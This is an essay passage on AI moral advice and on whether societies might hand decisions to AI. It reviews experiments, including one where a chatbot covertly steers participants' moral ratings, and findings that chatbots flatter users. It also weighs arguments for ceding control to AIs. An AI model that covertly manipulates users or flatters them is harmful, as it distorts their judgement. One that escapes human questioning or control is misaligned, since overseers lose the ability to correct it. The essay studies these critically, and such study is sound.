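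When a decision is hard, people often want a recommendation. Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020), in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, ran six experiments with 3,867 participants. The experiments compared advisers who recommended an option with advisers who left the decision to the person asking. Participants thought the advisers who left the decision to them were less competent and less helpful, paid them less, and were less likely to return to them or recommend them. Advisers did not expect this reaction. Participants preferred a recommendation even when both kinds of adviser provided expert guidance, but only when they found the decision difficult.

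In one experiment, participants who had not asked the doctor what to do still preferred the doctor who made a recommendation, according to ConsultantLive, a medical trade publication. It gives a p-value below 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the p-value doesn't measure how large the preference was. The main weakness is that participants were responding to imaginary situations. Medical Xpress (2020) describes one experiment about hypothetical investments and another in which people imagined a boss's feedback on a presentation. Participants didn't get angry at their advisers even when the outcome was bad, but nobody had lost real money. The experiments also measured what people thought of the adviser, not whether the advice was good.

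If the preference carries over to real decisions, the lawyer would probably think better of an oracle that said "teach" than of one that helped her work out what she wanted. A company competing for her business would then have a reason to sell her direct answers.

People do act on advice from chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. The randomised trial had about 2,300 participants in the UK, and 75% of those who received advice later said they had followed it. But the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to their well-being, as *Who's in Charge?* notes. Participants reported their own behaviour, and one short conversation may be too little to improve anyone's life. An average can also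 hide gains for some and losses for others. Still, the trial shows why the number of people who follow advice should not be treated as evidence that the advice helped.

Advice can also harm people other than the person who asks for it. *Tailored to you* reports that advice from chatbots tends to be more sycophantic than advice from people online, meaning that it more readily flatters or agrees with the person asking. *Who's in Charge?* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which conversations with sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. If the lawyer asks such a chatbot whether she was right to shout at a colleague, she may feel better and never apologize to the colleague.

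### Moral judgements after a short conversation

*ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment on moral advice from a chatbot, using the version of ChatGPT available in December 2022. The 767 American participants read an answer in which ChatGPT argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged a case of this kind. Their judgements moved in the direction of the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. In the case of pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, the majority judgement depended on which advice participants had read. But 80% of all participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Each participant judged one imaginary case straight after reading the advice, so the experiment couldn't show whether the effect lasted.

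Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed people for longer. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Of the remaining 53, 47 completed a second session 14 to 16 days later. Participants rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him.

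Participants rated each scenario, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating without saying so. If the first rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter judgement, and if the rating was above 5, it argued for a more lenient one. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot talked about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

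Only 26 of the people who returned had scenarios in all three conditions. Their average ratings were:

| Condition | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Arguing for strictness raised ratings by 1.25 points, and arguing for leniency lowered them by about 0.4. Among all 47 people who returned, the lenient chatbot lowered ratings by 0.5 points at first and by about 0.7 after two weeks. The immediate effects, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by how much scores vary), were 1.58 for strictness and 0.74 for leniency. An effect of 0.8 or more is usually considered large. After two weeks, the leniency effect was 1.04, and the strictness effect was 2.07 in the paper's abstract but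 2.27 in its main text. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger, but the ratings just after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly.

It is harder to show that the chatbot caused the lasting change, because the first rating determined which way it argued. Suppose someone's opinion of the manager varies between 5 and 7 from day to day. If she says 7 on the day of the experiment, her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody talks to her. This effect, called regression to the mean, tends to lower high ratings and raise low ones, which is also what the chatbot was trying to do. The control average stays near 5.4 partly because the changes in high and low ratings cancel out.

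Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the control scenarios that started above 5 from those that started below it. Just after the chat, ratings had changed for the scenarios the chatbot argued about but not for the matching controls, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high-rated controls fell too, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two had narrowed, so some of the difference the chatbot made had disappeared. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last with the change in the matching controls.

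The control chats also had nothing to do with morality. Thinking about nepotism for five minutes might change someone's opinion of it no matter who they talked to, and comparing it with a chat about cats can't rule that out. A chatbot that discussed the scenario without pushing in either direction would have been a better control.

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. That may be true, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like him.

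The paper's title refers to moral values, but the ratings measured how immoral people thought particular acts were. If the lawyer came to rate nepotism a 7 instead of a 5, that wouldn't show she cared more about fairness, because she might only have noticed that the manager's other staff would suffer. Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those answers was small and had disappeared after two weeks. They also used scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, where opinions are probably easiest to change.

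The chatbot worked much like the oracle that selects true facts for their effect. It was instructed to emphasize foreseeable harm and people's duties when arguing for a stricter judgement, and pressure and good motives when arguing for a more lenient one. These are all sensible considerations, but the chatbot chose which to mention based on the participant's rating, so it would have argued for leniency to one person and strictness to another about the same manager.

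*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same dilemmas. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They had only their own moral judgement to go on, so the credentials problem applies here. The experiment shows that a chatbot can seem as wise as a professional ethicist, but participants may simply have preferred its style. They were also judging advice to strangers and didn't have to live by it.

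People don't accept everything a chatbot recommends. *Tailored to you* mentions a 2026 experiment, also by a group led by Landes, that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few participants adopted badly justified advice. This is encouraging if good justifications usually go with good advice, but a capable chatbot can write a good justification for either side of a moral question.

### What people hand over to chatbots

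Experiments put people in situations that researchers have designed. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, instead examines how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in ordinary life. They used AI models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and looked for three dangers:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her.
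- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands over judgements about what is good, right or important.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

Each danger could be mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases of all three were rare, each occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The lawyer's question about her career belongs with the personal topics, where the risk is greater.

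The classifiers had to distinguish users who handed a value judgement over to the chatbot from users who developed their own. In one example from their instructions, a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The chatbot asks what worries her, she thinks about seeming judgemental and about being supportive, and she reaches her own conclusion, which counts as no distortion. In another, a user wants to study art but her parents want her to study engineering, and the chatbot tells her that they are right and she should listen to them. One such answer is enough for a moderate rating because the stakes are high and the chatbot is very confident. A user who says across several areas of life that she trusts the chatbot's judgement more than her own would get a severe rating.

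By these criteria, the lawyer could get a severe rating even for consulting a perfect oracle, because the classification measures how much of the judging she does herself, regardless of whether the answers are true. That fits the researchers' view that values are personal and that each person has to discover her own. A realist would object that a true answer about what is good may correct her values, but he could still accept the statistics as a measure of how often people defer.

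These conversations show only a *potential* for distortion, because one transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand or did afterwards. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found such signs for reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and for action distortion in about 270 (0.018%). Some users had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude, then complained that the words weren't really their own.

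The researchers found no cases in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because they had no confirmed examples to test their classifier on. Regret is also a poor sign of distortion, because someone whose values had really changed would judge the result by her new values and might be grateful, like a convert to a cult.

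Users' approval can be unreliable, as a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations shows. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was much lower when there were signs that a user had acted against her own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Like the experiments by Kassirer and colleagues, this suggests that people enjoy having someone else decide, though nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

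The figures are rough. In a sample of 50 conversations, the main classifier's ratings matched a person's exactly about 74% of the time and were within one level about 96% of the time. An earlier screening step discarded roughly 12% of the conversations that should have received a closer look. Users of other chatbots may also behave differently.

### Verdicts, questions and joint reasoning

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system meant to help people make moral decisions or become better at making them. Landes and colleagues distinguish authority machines, which users obey, from inspiration machines, which lead users to see things for themselves. They favour inspiration machines because they think moral enhancement must at least improve a person's motives, so that she does what is right for its own sake. If the lawyer tells a client about a mistake only because an adviser told her to,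 she has acted well, but by this standard the adviser hasn't improved her.

Their argument is philosophical, but they mention two relevant findings about other skills. People who constantly rely on satellite navigation become worse at finding their way, while professional Go players improved after studying how AI systems play. The Go players had to work out for themselves why an unfamiliar move was good. Moral skill may develop in the same way, but the lawyer can't check for improvement by counting wins, as a Go player can.

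The best-known design for an inspiration machine is a Socratic assistant, which questions the user instead of telling her what to do. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed one, which other writers call SocrAI. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that it could count as a moral expert. On the definition they adopt, a moral expert either knows what people ought to do or can help them see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do, perhaps by questioning them. They think the second kind especially respects the user's autonomy because it leaves the decision to her.

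The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment looked very much like a Socratic assistant. Its instructions described it as an empathetic ethics coach with a neutral position. It asked participants for their reasons, offered comparisons, ended each turn with an open question, and never asked them to change a rating. But it used these methods to push them in a direction chosen beforehand. An adviser that asks questions can therefore be as manipulative as one that gives orders, and the manipulation is harder to notice because the user feels that she reached the conclusion herself. To find out whether such an adviser is steering her, the lawyer would need to know how it chooses its questions.

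A third design, the personal adviser, reasons with the user about her own values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, contrasts it with generic advisers, which come with a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. A user has little reason to choose a generic adviser unless she already accepts its creed, and it can only keep defending that creed however much she changes. A personal adviser would learn her values from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of her behaviour. Lang recommends using several sources, because people describe themselves inaccurately and behaviour is easy to misread.

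The personal adviser then builds two models of the user, one of her as she is and one of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to be. Suppose she is staying with a generous host who offers her meat, and she asks whether to eat it. The adviser compares the two models and gives the answer most likely to bring her closer to her aspirational self. If she aspires above all to be a good guest, it may recommend eating the meat, and if she aspires to be a vegetarian, it may suggest politely refusing.

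### Which self should a personal adviser serve?

The person someone wants to be can change, which creates what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep serving the user's original values, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values or aspirations the user has now. Suppose the lawyer tells her adviser in January that she wants to become a partner at her firm, and in June that she wants to teach. An anchored adviser would treat teaching as a distraction and keep pushing her towards partnership. An adviser that chased the horizon would help her resign in June, and might help her apply for her old job if she changed her mind after one bad week of teaching.

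A compromise would be for the adviser to update slowly. Say she has always rated law 8 and teaching 5, and now starts rating law 3 and teaching 9. Each week, the adviser moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards her latest ratings. After three weeks it estimates law at about 6.6 and teaching at 6.1, so it still recommends law. In the fourth week law falls to 6.3 and teaching rises to 6.4, so it recommends teaching. But it would do the same if she had just had four miserable weeks at work and was about to recover. A slower adviser would ignore more temporary dips, but would take longer to notice a real change in what she values. No speed is right for both cases, because the ratings don't show why they changed.

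Lang thinks the adviser has to discuss this with her, a method he calls co-reasoning. The adviser should do more than flatter her, but it shouldn't replace her judgement. It would point out conflicts between what she says she values, what she wants to value and what she does. It would sometimes ask whether she is really reconsidering an ambition or just finding it hard to live up to. It would not accept a radical change without an equally strong justification, such as a transformative experience. If she said in June that a fortnight in a school had shown her something she could not have imagined, it would have a reason to revise its model of who she wants to be.

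The designers would still have to decide which justifications are strong enough, which would involve deciding which changes in values are legitimate. Lang also admits that the aspirational self may be incomplete, contradictory or romanticized. If the lawyer's ideal teacher comes from a film, an adviser that helps her become that person may lead her into a job that doesn't exist.

Unlike the oracle, a personal adviser of this sort aims to give reasons that already carry some weight with the user, and doesn't try to make her care about new things. If nothing the lawyer cares about favours teaching, the adviser has no reason to recommend it, even if it would be better for her, whereas the oracle would recommend it anyway. When two careers are on a par, the personal adviser could help her see that she faces a hard choice, remind her of past commitments, and leave the decision to her.

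Researchers have tested verdicts more than anything else. Levitt's coin gave verdicts without reasons, Kassirer and colleagues compared recommendations with leaving people to decide, and Krügel and colleagues tested verdicts that came with arguments. Teng and colleagues tested Socratic questioning, but only when it served a hidden aim. Lang's co-reasoning adviser is still a proposal, and he says people will have to build and study such advisers to learn how best to capture a user's values. The closest example he describes is DigiDan, a language model trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers couldn't reliably tell its answers from Dennett's own. This shows that a model can imitate someone's published opinions, but Dennett left a large body of writing and most users have not. It doesn't show that talking to such a model would help anyone.

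In a fairer comparison, researchers would randomly assign undecided people to one of the three advisers, take the advisers away after six months, and ask the participants a year later what they do, what they care about and what reasons they can give. This could show which adviser people learn to do without. Without a reliable oracle, the researchers would still have to judge for themselves whether the participants' new values were better.

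## Should a society adopt the answers, or let a genie act on them?

Unlike a personal adviser's advice, a law binds the lawyer whether or not she agrees with it. Suppose her country asks the oracle whether it would be better to close its fish farms, and the oracle says yes. Some voters are delighted, but many more like cheap salmon and don't care much about fish. The farmers would lose their living. Someone still has to decide whether to impose the better option on people who don't want it.

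### Being right and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks nobody gains a right to rule just by being right. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate in that online magazine, he rejects the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. He thinks this is no better than arguing that I should rule because I am right about what the law should be. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, sets out the reasoning Estlund opposes:

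1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If so, the people who know the answers should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats deny the first or second claim, but Estlund attacks the third. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he requires rulers to justify their power in terms that nobody has a "qualified" ground for rejecting. He doesn't say exactly which grounds are qualified, but a man who objects that an arrangement fails to make him king doesn't have one. A mistaken ground can be qualified, so someone who doubts that the pope is a moral expert has a qualified ground even if the pope really is an expert.

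The economist Bryan Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He suspects that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. Jason Brennan goes further than Caplan in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, arguing that people have a right to competent rulers, so universal suffrage is unjust as well. He concedes that rule by the competent also seems open to qualified objections, but thinks it is the lesser injustice.

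If everyone accepts the oracle as reliable, nobody can object that its expertise is in doubt. The oracle also fits an exception that Estlund finds in Aristotle. Aristotle thought that even the wisest person usually decides better with others than alone, but that someone should rule if they are so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would do more harm than good.

Estlund doesn't have to accept that conclusion, because he said expertise justifies authority *only if* others can accept the claim to it, and something more may be necessary. In a later draft, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), he considers a right against "asymmetrical subjection", being under someone's legal power without having the same power over them. Voters in a democracy have equal power over one another. He asks whether a large enough gap in competence could override this right, as it does when parents overrule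 a young child. The gap alone can't justify overruling someone, because nobody may overrule a competent adult just by being more competent. The person's own competence must also fall below some threshold.

Everyone can consult the oracle, so most voters would meet any reasonable threshold of knowledge. A graduate would know no more than a fisherman about whether to close the farms, so the argument for giving graduates extra votes would disappear. Anyone who still wants a genie to close the farms without the voters' approval has to claim that voters would hear the truth and fail to act on it.

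Real societies are unlikely to agree about an oracle. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often raise complex issues on which robust expertise isn't available. Even with a perfect oracle, whoever chooses the questions has power. A government could ask whether to close the farms without asking whether to compensate the farmers.

### Acting on what everyone would want

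A genie could skip this debate. Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving a machine a way to find out what it should do, instead of a finished list of values. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in the 2004 paper that introduced Fred and his boxes. The machine would predict what people would want if they were wiser, and act where their wishes agreed:

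1. **Know more.** It replaces each person's false beliefs with true ones, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
2. **Think faster.** It predicts what she would prefer after more thought, or with a better mind.
3. **Be more the person she wishes to be.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. The machine doesn't count the murder among his wishes.
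4. **Grow up farther together.** It predicts how people would influence one another, because they don't form their values alone in padded cells.
5. **Look for agreement.** It acts where people's wishes cohere, and leaves options open where the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made.
6. **Check the process itself.** It asks which desires people would want it to count, and whether they would want such a machine at all. If they wouldn't, it replaces itself or shuts down.

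People's extrapolated wishes will sometimes conflict. Yudkowsky didn't want a majority vote, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. (A wish is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if she were offered one and complain if she weren't.) He gave no formula, but for illustration we could multiply the share of people who have a wish by its strength, from 0 to 10, and its clarity, from 0 to 1. If 60% weakly and confusedly want to keep the fish farms, their wish weighs 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. If 10% strongly and clearly want to close them, theirs weighs 0.1 × 8 × 1 = 0.8.

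The farms might stay open anyway, because he wanted the machine to need more agreement for making something specific happen than for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He also thought the machine should stop instead of guessing if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict.

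Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they might suit a good world to live in, but that a strong enough agreement should be able to replace the starting process entirely. If the programmers built compromise in from the start, people would have to compromise even about how to stop compromising. For a similar reason, he didn't want to begin by giving each person her own wish. A collective process could later choose to leave individuals alone, but individuals with separate wishes would have no way to revise the rules that divided them.

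In his best argument for including everyone, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers whose values he finds abhorrent but who honestly fear making a moral mistake, and asks what advice he could give them. They would ignore advice to copy his values, but they might accept advice to look beyond their present opinions and include all of humanity, and they would want him to do the same. The argument gives people who disagree deeply a rule they might all accept, which is roughly what Estlund asks for, but it doesn't show that extrapolated humanity would be right about anything.

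But nobody takes part in the conversation that the machine predicts. A farmer who hears that a wiser version of himself voted to close his farm can't question that version or check that the machine predicted him correctly. Yudkowsky sets a stricter rule for people who help their friends. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend must accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to run one another's lives. He thinks genies need different precautions, since a genie that obeyed Fred's most dangerous wish could kill him. That danger is a good reason to refuse some wishes, but a weaker reason to take away someone's livelihood.

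The programmers could appoint what he calls a Last Judge to look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. Even this safeguard worries him, because a judge from our time could veto moral progress. Someone from the America of 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but horrified by interracial marriage. The problem of choosing among one person's many ideal selves also now arises for billions of people, whose selves would influence one another.

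### Acting on what is right

Extrapolated volition is a subjectivist's genie, since it acts on what people would want. If realists are right, wiser people might still agree on something wrong. Fish also have no vote in it. (Yudkowsky left it to the majority's extrapolated wishes to decide whether chimpanzees should have one.)

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed the simpler instruction to do whatever is morally right. Programmers wouldn't need to know what that was, because the machine would work it out. They also wouldn't have to decide how much agreement was enough or whose wishes to count. They could tell the machine to fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down if there were no moral facts.

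But the right action might be terrible for us. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the machine might turn everything, including our bodies, into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom therefore suggested telling the machine to choose whichever morally *permissible* action humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. This leaves people some choice if morality permits many futures, but if it permits only the best one, both instructions require the same action.

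### The argument for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would keep doing moral philosophy and change their values in response to good arguments. They would pursue whatever is objectively best, or a reasonable compromise between human values if nothing is objectively best. He approves of similar language in Anthropic's guidance for Claude, where the company says it hopes Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise a consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow towards.

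He sets six conditions for handing over:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals.
- **Philosophical ability:** they want to find moral truths, and sometimes hold views that no person holds. Surveys of philosophers could help to test this.
- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to change their values.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
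- **Intelligence:** they are far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions.
- **Testing:** they have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then as advisers on important decisions.

Running a company well doesn't show that an AI knows what a company is for. Philosophers who assess its ethics face the credentials problem again. The conditions also conflict, because an AI that never changes its values meets the demand for stability but violates the ban on lock-in. If it does change them, someone has to judge whether its reasons are good.

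He thinks AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than human decision-makers. He also thinks small moral mistakes could waste nearly everything the future could contain. For example, totalism ranks populations by adding up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level view first subtracts a fixed level from each person's welfare. Imagine one world with 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 1, and another with 100 people who each have a welfare of 5. Under totalism they score 1,000 and 500, so the first is better. With a critical level of 2, the first scores 1,000 × (1 − 2) = −1,000 and the second 100 × (5 − 2) = 300, so the second is better. A totalist's ideal future could therefore be a disaster on the critical-level view.

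Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a good compromise between moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that an unguided future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Rough scores would be 100 for the best future, 10 for the compromise and 1 for an unguided future. If handing over leads either to the best future or to one worth nothing, it beats an unguided future whenever its chance of success is above 1%. But if failure would be as bad as success is good, with a score of −100, the chance of success has to be above 50.5%. His guesses about value therefore make the gamble look attractive only if the worst failures are very unlikely or not so terrible, so the case for handing over depends heavily on the alignment condition. He agrees that nobody should hand over before meeting it, unless the alternative is worse.

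### Would people ignore the truth?

He says people could keep control and only take advice from AIs, but he thinks they would mostly ignore surprising moral advice. People who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely change what they do. Most people spend little time working out how to do good with their careers. He also points to a selection effect. People have already made the moral changes they least resisted, so an AI's most radical advice will probably be the advice they resist most.

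This evidence shows that knowing what is right often isn't enough. But it comes from people acting alone on contested arguments, not from voters who have all accepted a tested oracle. A shopper who gives up salmon makes a sacrifice and saves very few fish if everyone else keeps buying it. Closing every farm by vote would require no greater sacrifice from her and would save far more fish. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire and to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, without waiting for each owner to free his slaves. But that vote took decades of campaigning, during which slaves continued to suffer, as farmed fish would during a similar delay.

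If people ignore moral truths, they may not agree to hand power to AIs that follow those truths. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that each side of a moral dispute might agree because it expects the AIs to share its view. Suppose three groups hold incompatible views and each is 80% confident that the AIs will agree with it. Their confidence adds up to 240%, though at most one group can be right. They would agree largely out of overconfidence, and at least two groups would be disappointed when it was too late to refuse.

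He also compares handing over to letting future generations decide, which most people accept even though their descendants will disagree with them. But parents talk to their children and bring them up, and the children gain power gradually, while their parents can still argue with them. A handover could share some of these features only if it were slow.

### People who don't want surprising values

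An environmentalist may care about particular forests without caring about whatever turns out to be best. She cares de re but not de dicto, in the terms used for the lawyer's wish for a better life. Bentham's Bulldog gives several reasons for her to accept the handover anyway.

One argument is that her values won't last. Either someone locks present values in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced theirs on every later society, or values will drift, probably towards whichever ones spread most easily. If values will become alien to us anyway, he would prefer that they move towards the truth. This is a good reason not to expect future people to share our tastes, but it doesn't account for the difference between Daniel, who came to love jazz by listening, and Elsa, whom a cult changed. The environmentalist can accept that her grandchildren will argue their way to new values and still object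 to a machine that acts on values none of them hold.

He also argues that people have reason to do what they would want after more reflection. Someone who would refuse a drink if she knew it was poisoned has a reason to refuse it now. But she already wants to stay alive, so her case is like Fred's diamond. A follower of Bernard Williams would deny that the example extends to values she could not reach from anything she cares about.

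His last reason is that few people believe in moral facts without caring about them. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people would ignore moral advice. In making that claim, he says that most people care about the particular moral issues that move them and have little desire to do whatever is best, which is the environmentalist's attitude. He could reply that people do care on reflection but are too weak-willed to act. If so, the AIs would be helping them keep a commitment. But then people should be willing to make that commitment themselves, and it would be worth asking them.

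He offers a deal to people who remain unwilling. Humans would keep control of the solar system and a generous share of other resources, and the AIs would decide how to use most of the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth, while nearly all the resources are elsewhere. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in our galaxy. Bostrom had imagined a similar arrangement, in which a pleasure-maximizing machine would spare the Milky Way.

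The deal seems much fairer than overruling people, but it leaves some of the worst moral errors uncorrected. The fish farms are on Earth, so they could stay open. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for the sake of everything further away. People might also be horrified by what the AIs did with distant galaxies, such as filling them with enormous numbers of lives barely worth living.

The AIs would also have to keep the deal once they had almost all the power. They are supposed to change their minds in response to moral arguments, and one day they might conclude that leaving Earth to humans allows too much suffering. To protect humans, the designers would have to lock in the promise, even though under the third condition, AIs shouldn't lock in their values without strong reason. A promise might be a good exception, but if humans can make this one, they can ask for others.

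### Why people might decide for themselves

People who want humanity to direct its own future don't have to claim that it would make better decisions than a genie. Parents who secretly arranged their adult daughter's career and marriage would wrong her even if she flourished. Even if a genie closed the farms, made no mistakes and treated everyone kindly, citizens might have a similar complaint if they couldn't question, replace or stop it, because they would be free only as long as the genie allowed it.

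There may also be no best future for the genie to find. A society might choose a quiet life with old crafts and close families, or it might choose exploration and constant change. If these are on a par, an honest oracle will say so. A genie would have to choose anyway, and its superior knowledge would give it no reason to prefer either. The people who will live in that society have a much better claim to choose, and by choosing a way of life they can make it one they stand for.

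Bentham's Bulldog replies that if self-government is valuable, wise AIs will know this and leave people enough of it. They might even refuse the power he wants to give them. But people would then have to rely on the AIs to decide whether people have a right to govern themselves. That may be tolerable with a perfect genie, though it doesn't give the citizens the security they asked for.

His better reply is that voters also decide for those they leave out. Slave owners who voted to keep slavery were not just governing themselves, and neither are people who vote to keep fish in pain. He expects most future minds to be digital, and thinks humans may neglect them on an enormous scale. Estlund also notes that political decisions affect other people profoundly, which weakens the comparison with running one's own life. The case for self-direction, though strong when people choose how to live together,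 is therefore weak when they choose how much others must suffer for it.

One way to represent the others is to give conscious digital minds political rights. Bentham's Bulldog considers this a promising form of handover. Digital minds would soon outnumber humans, but they would rule as fellow citizens, not because they were wiser. This avoids Estlund's objection to rule by experts, but a company that could copy one mind a million times might control a million votes.

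A genie could also do less. Yudkowsky thought a good future might have a small set of background rules that people could understand, with no machine arranging the details of their lives. A genie that only enforced such rules could prevent torture and leave people to choose between crafts and exploration. People would still have to agree on the rules, and one of the first disputes would be whether the rules should cover fish.

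### Asking which value is wiser

Other researchers want to improve what people decide together. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed a way to collect values for training chatbots and tried it with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics.

Each participant chose one of three people who might ask a chatbot a question: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or a user who wants to know what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the participant had made and what they had paid attention to in making them. It turned the answers into a "values card", a list of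 things to look for, which might include people in the girl's life with more experience who could give her perspective. GPT-4 left out considerations that were only means to something else. For someone choosing a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open doesn't.

Participants next judged whether one value was wiser than another in a particular situation. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered or balances it with something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting map, which they call a moral graph,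 had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If one person thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, D gains some support from the first judgement too. This can help a value that few people would have thought of themselves. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, climbed this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is an encouraging example of people with relevant experience influencing people without it, though it is only one value.

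On a five-point scale, 89.1% of participants gave the process a 4 or 5 for representing them well. Participants also saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These figures suggest that people can accept a result in which their own value doesn't win, which matters a great deal to Estlund.

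These results don't show that the winning values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants saw no stories supporting the opposite change. They may partly have been judging how well GPT-4 wrote, and the researchers admit that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. The process took about 15 minutes, and all the participants were American. People can also agree on how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl but disagree about whether abortion should be legal. Klingefjord and colleagues say their method doesn't resolve conflicts that are really about power, and they suggest voting or separate models for those.

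An oracle could use a moral graph to teach. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could add new values and arrows for people to check, so that its morality would develop in steps they could follow. The oracle might start from a voter's dislike of cruelty to dogs, and only later raise the treatment of farmed fish. But if there are ten steps, and each convinces 90% of those who accepted the one before, only about 35% will accept them all (0.9¹⁰). Small steps can also lead people somewhere bad, as when a cult draws in members gradually, so people would need to judge the conclusion as well as each step.

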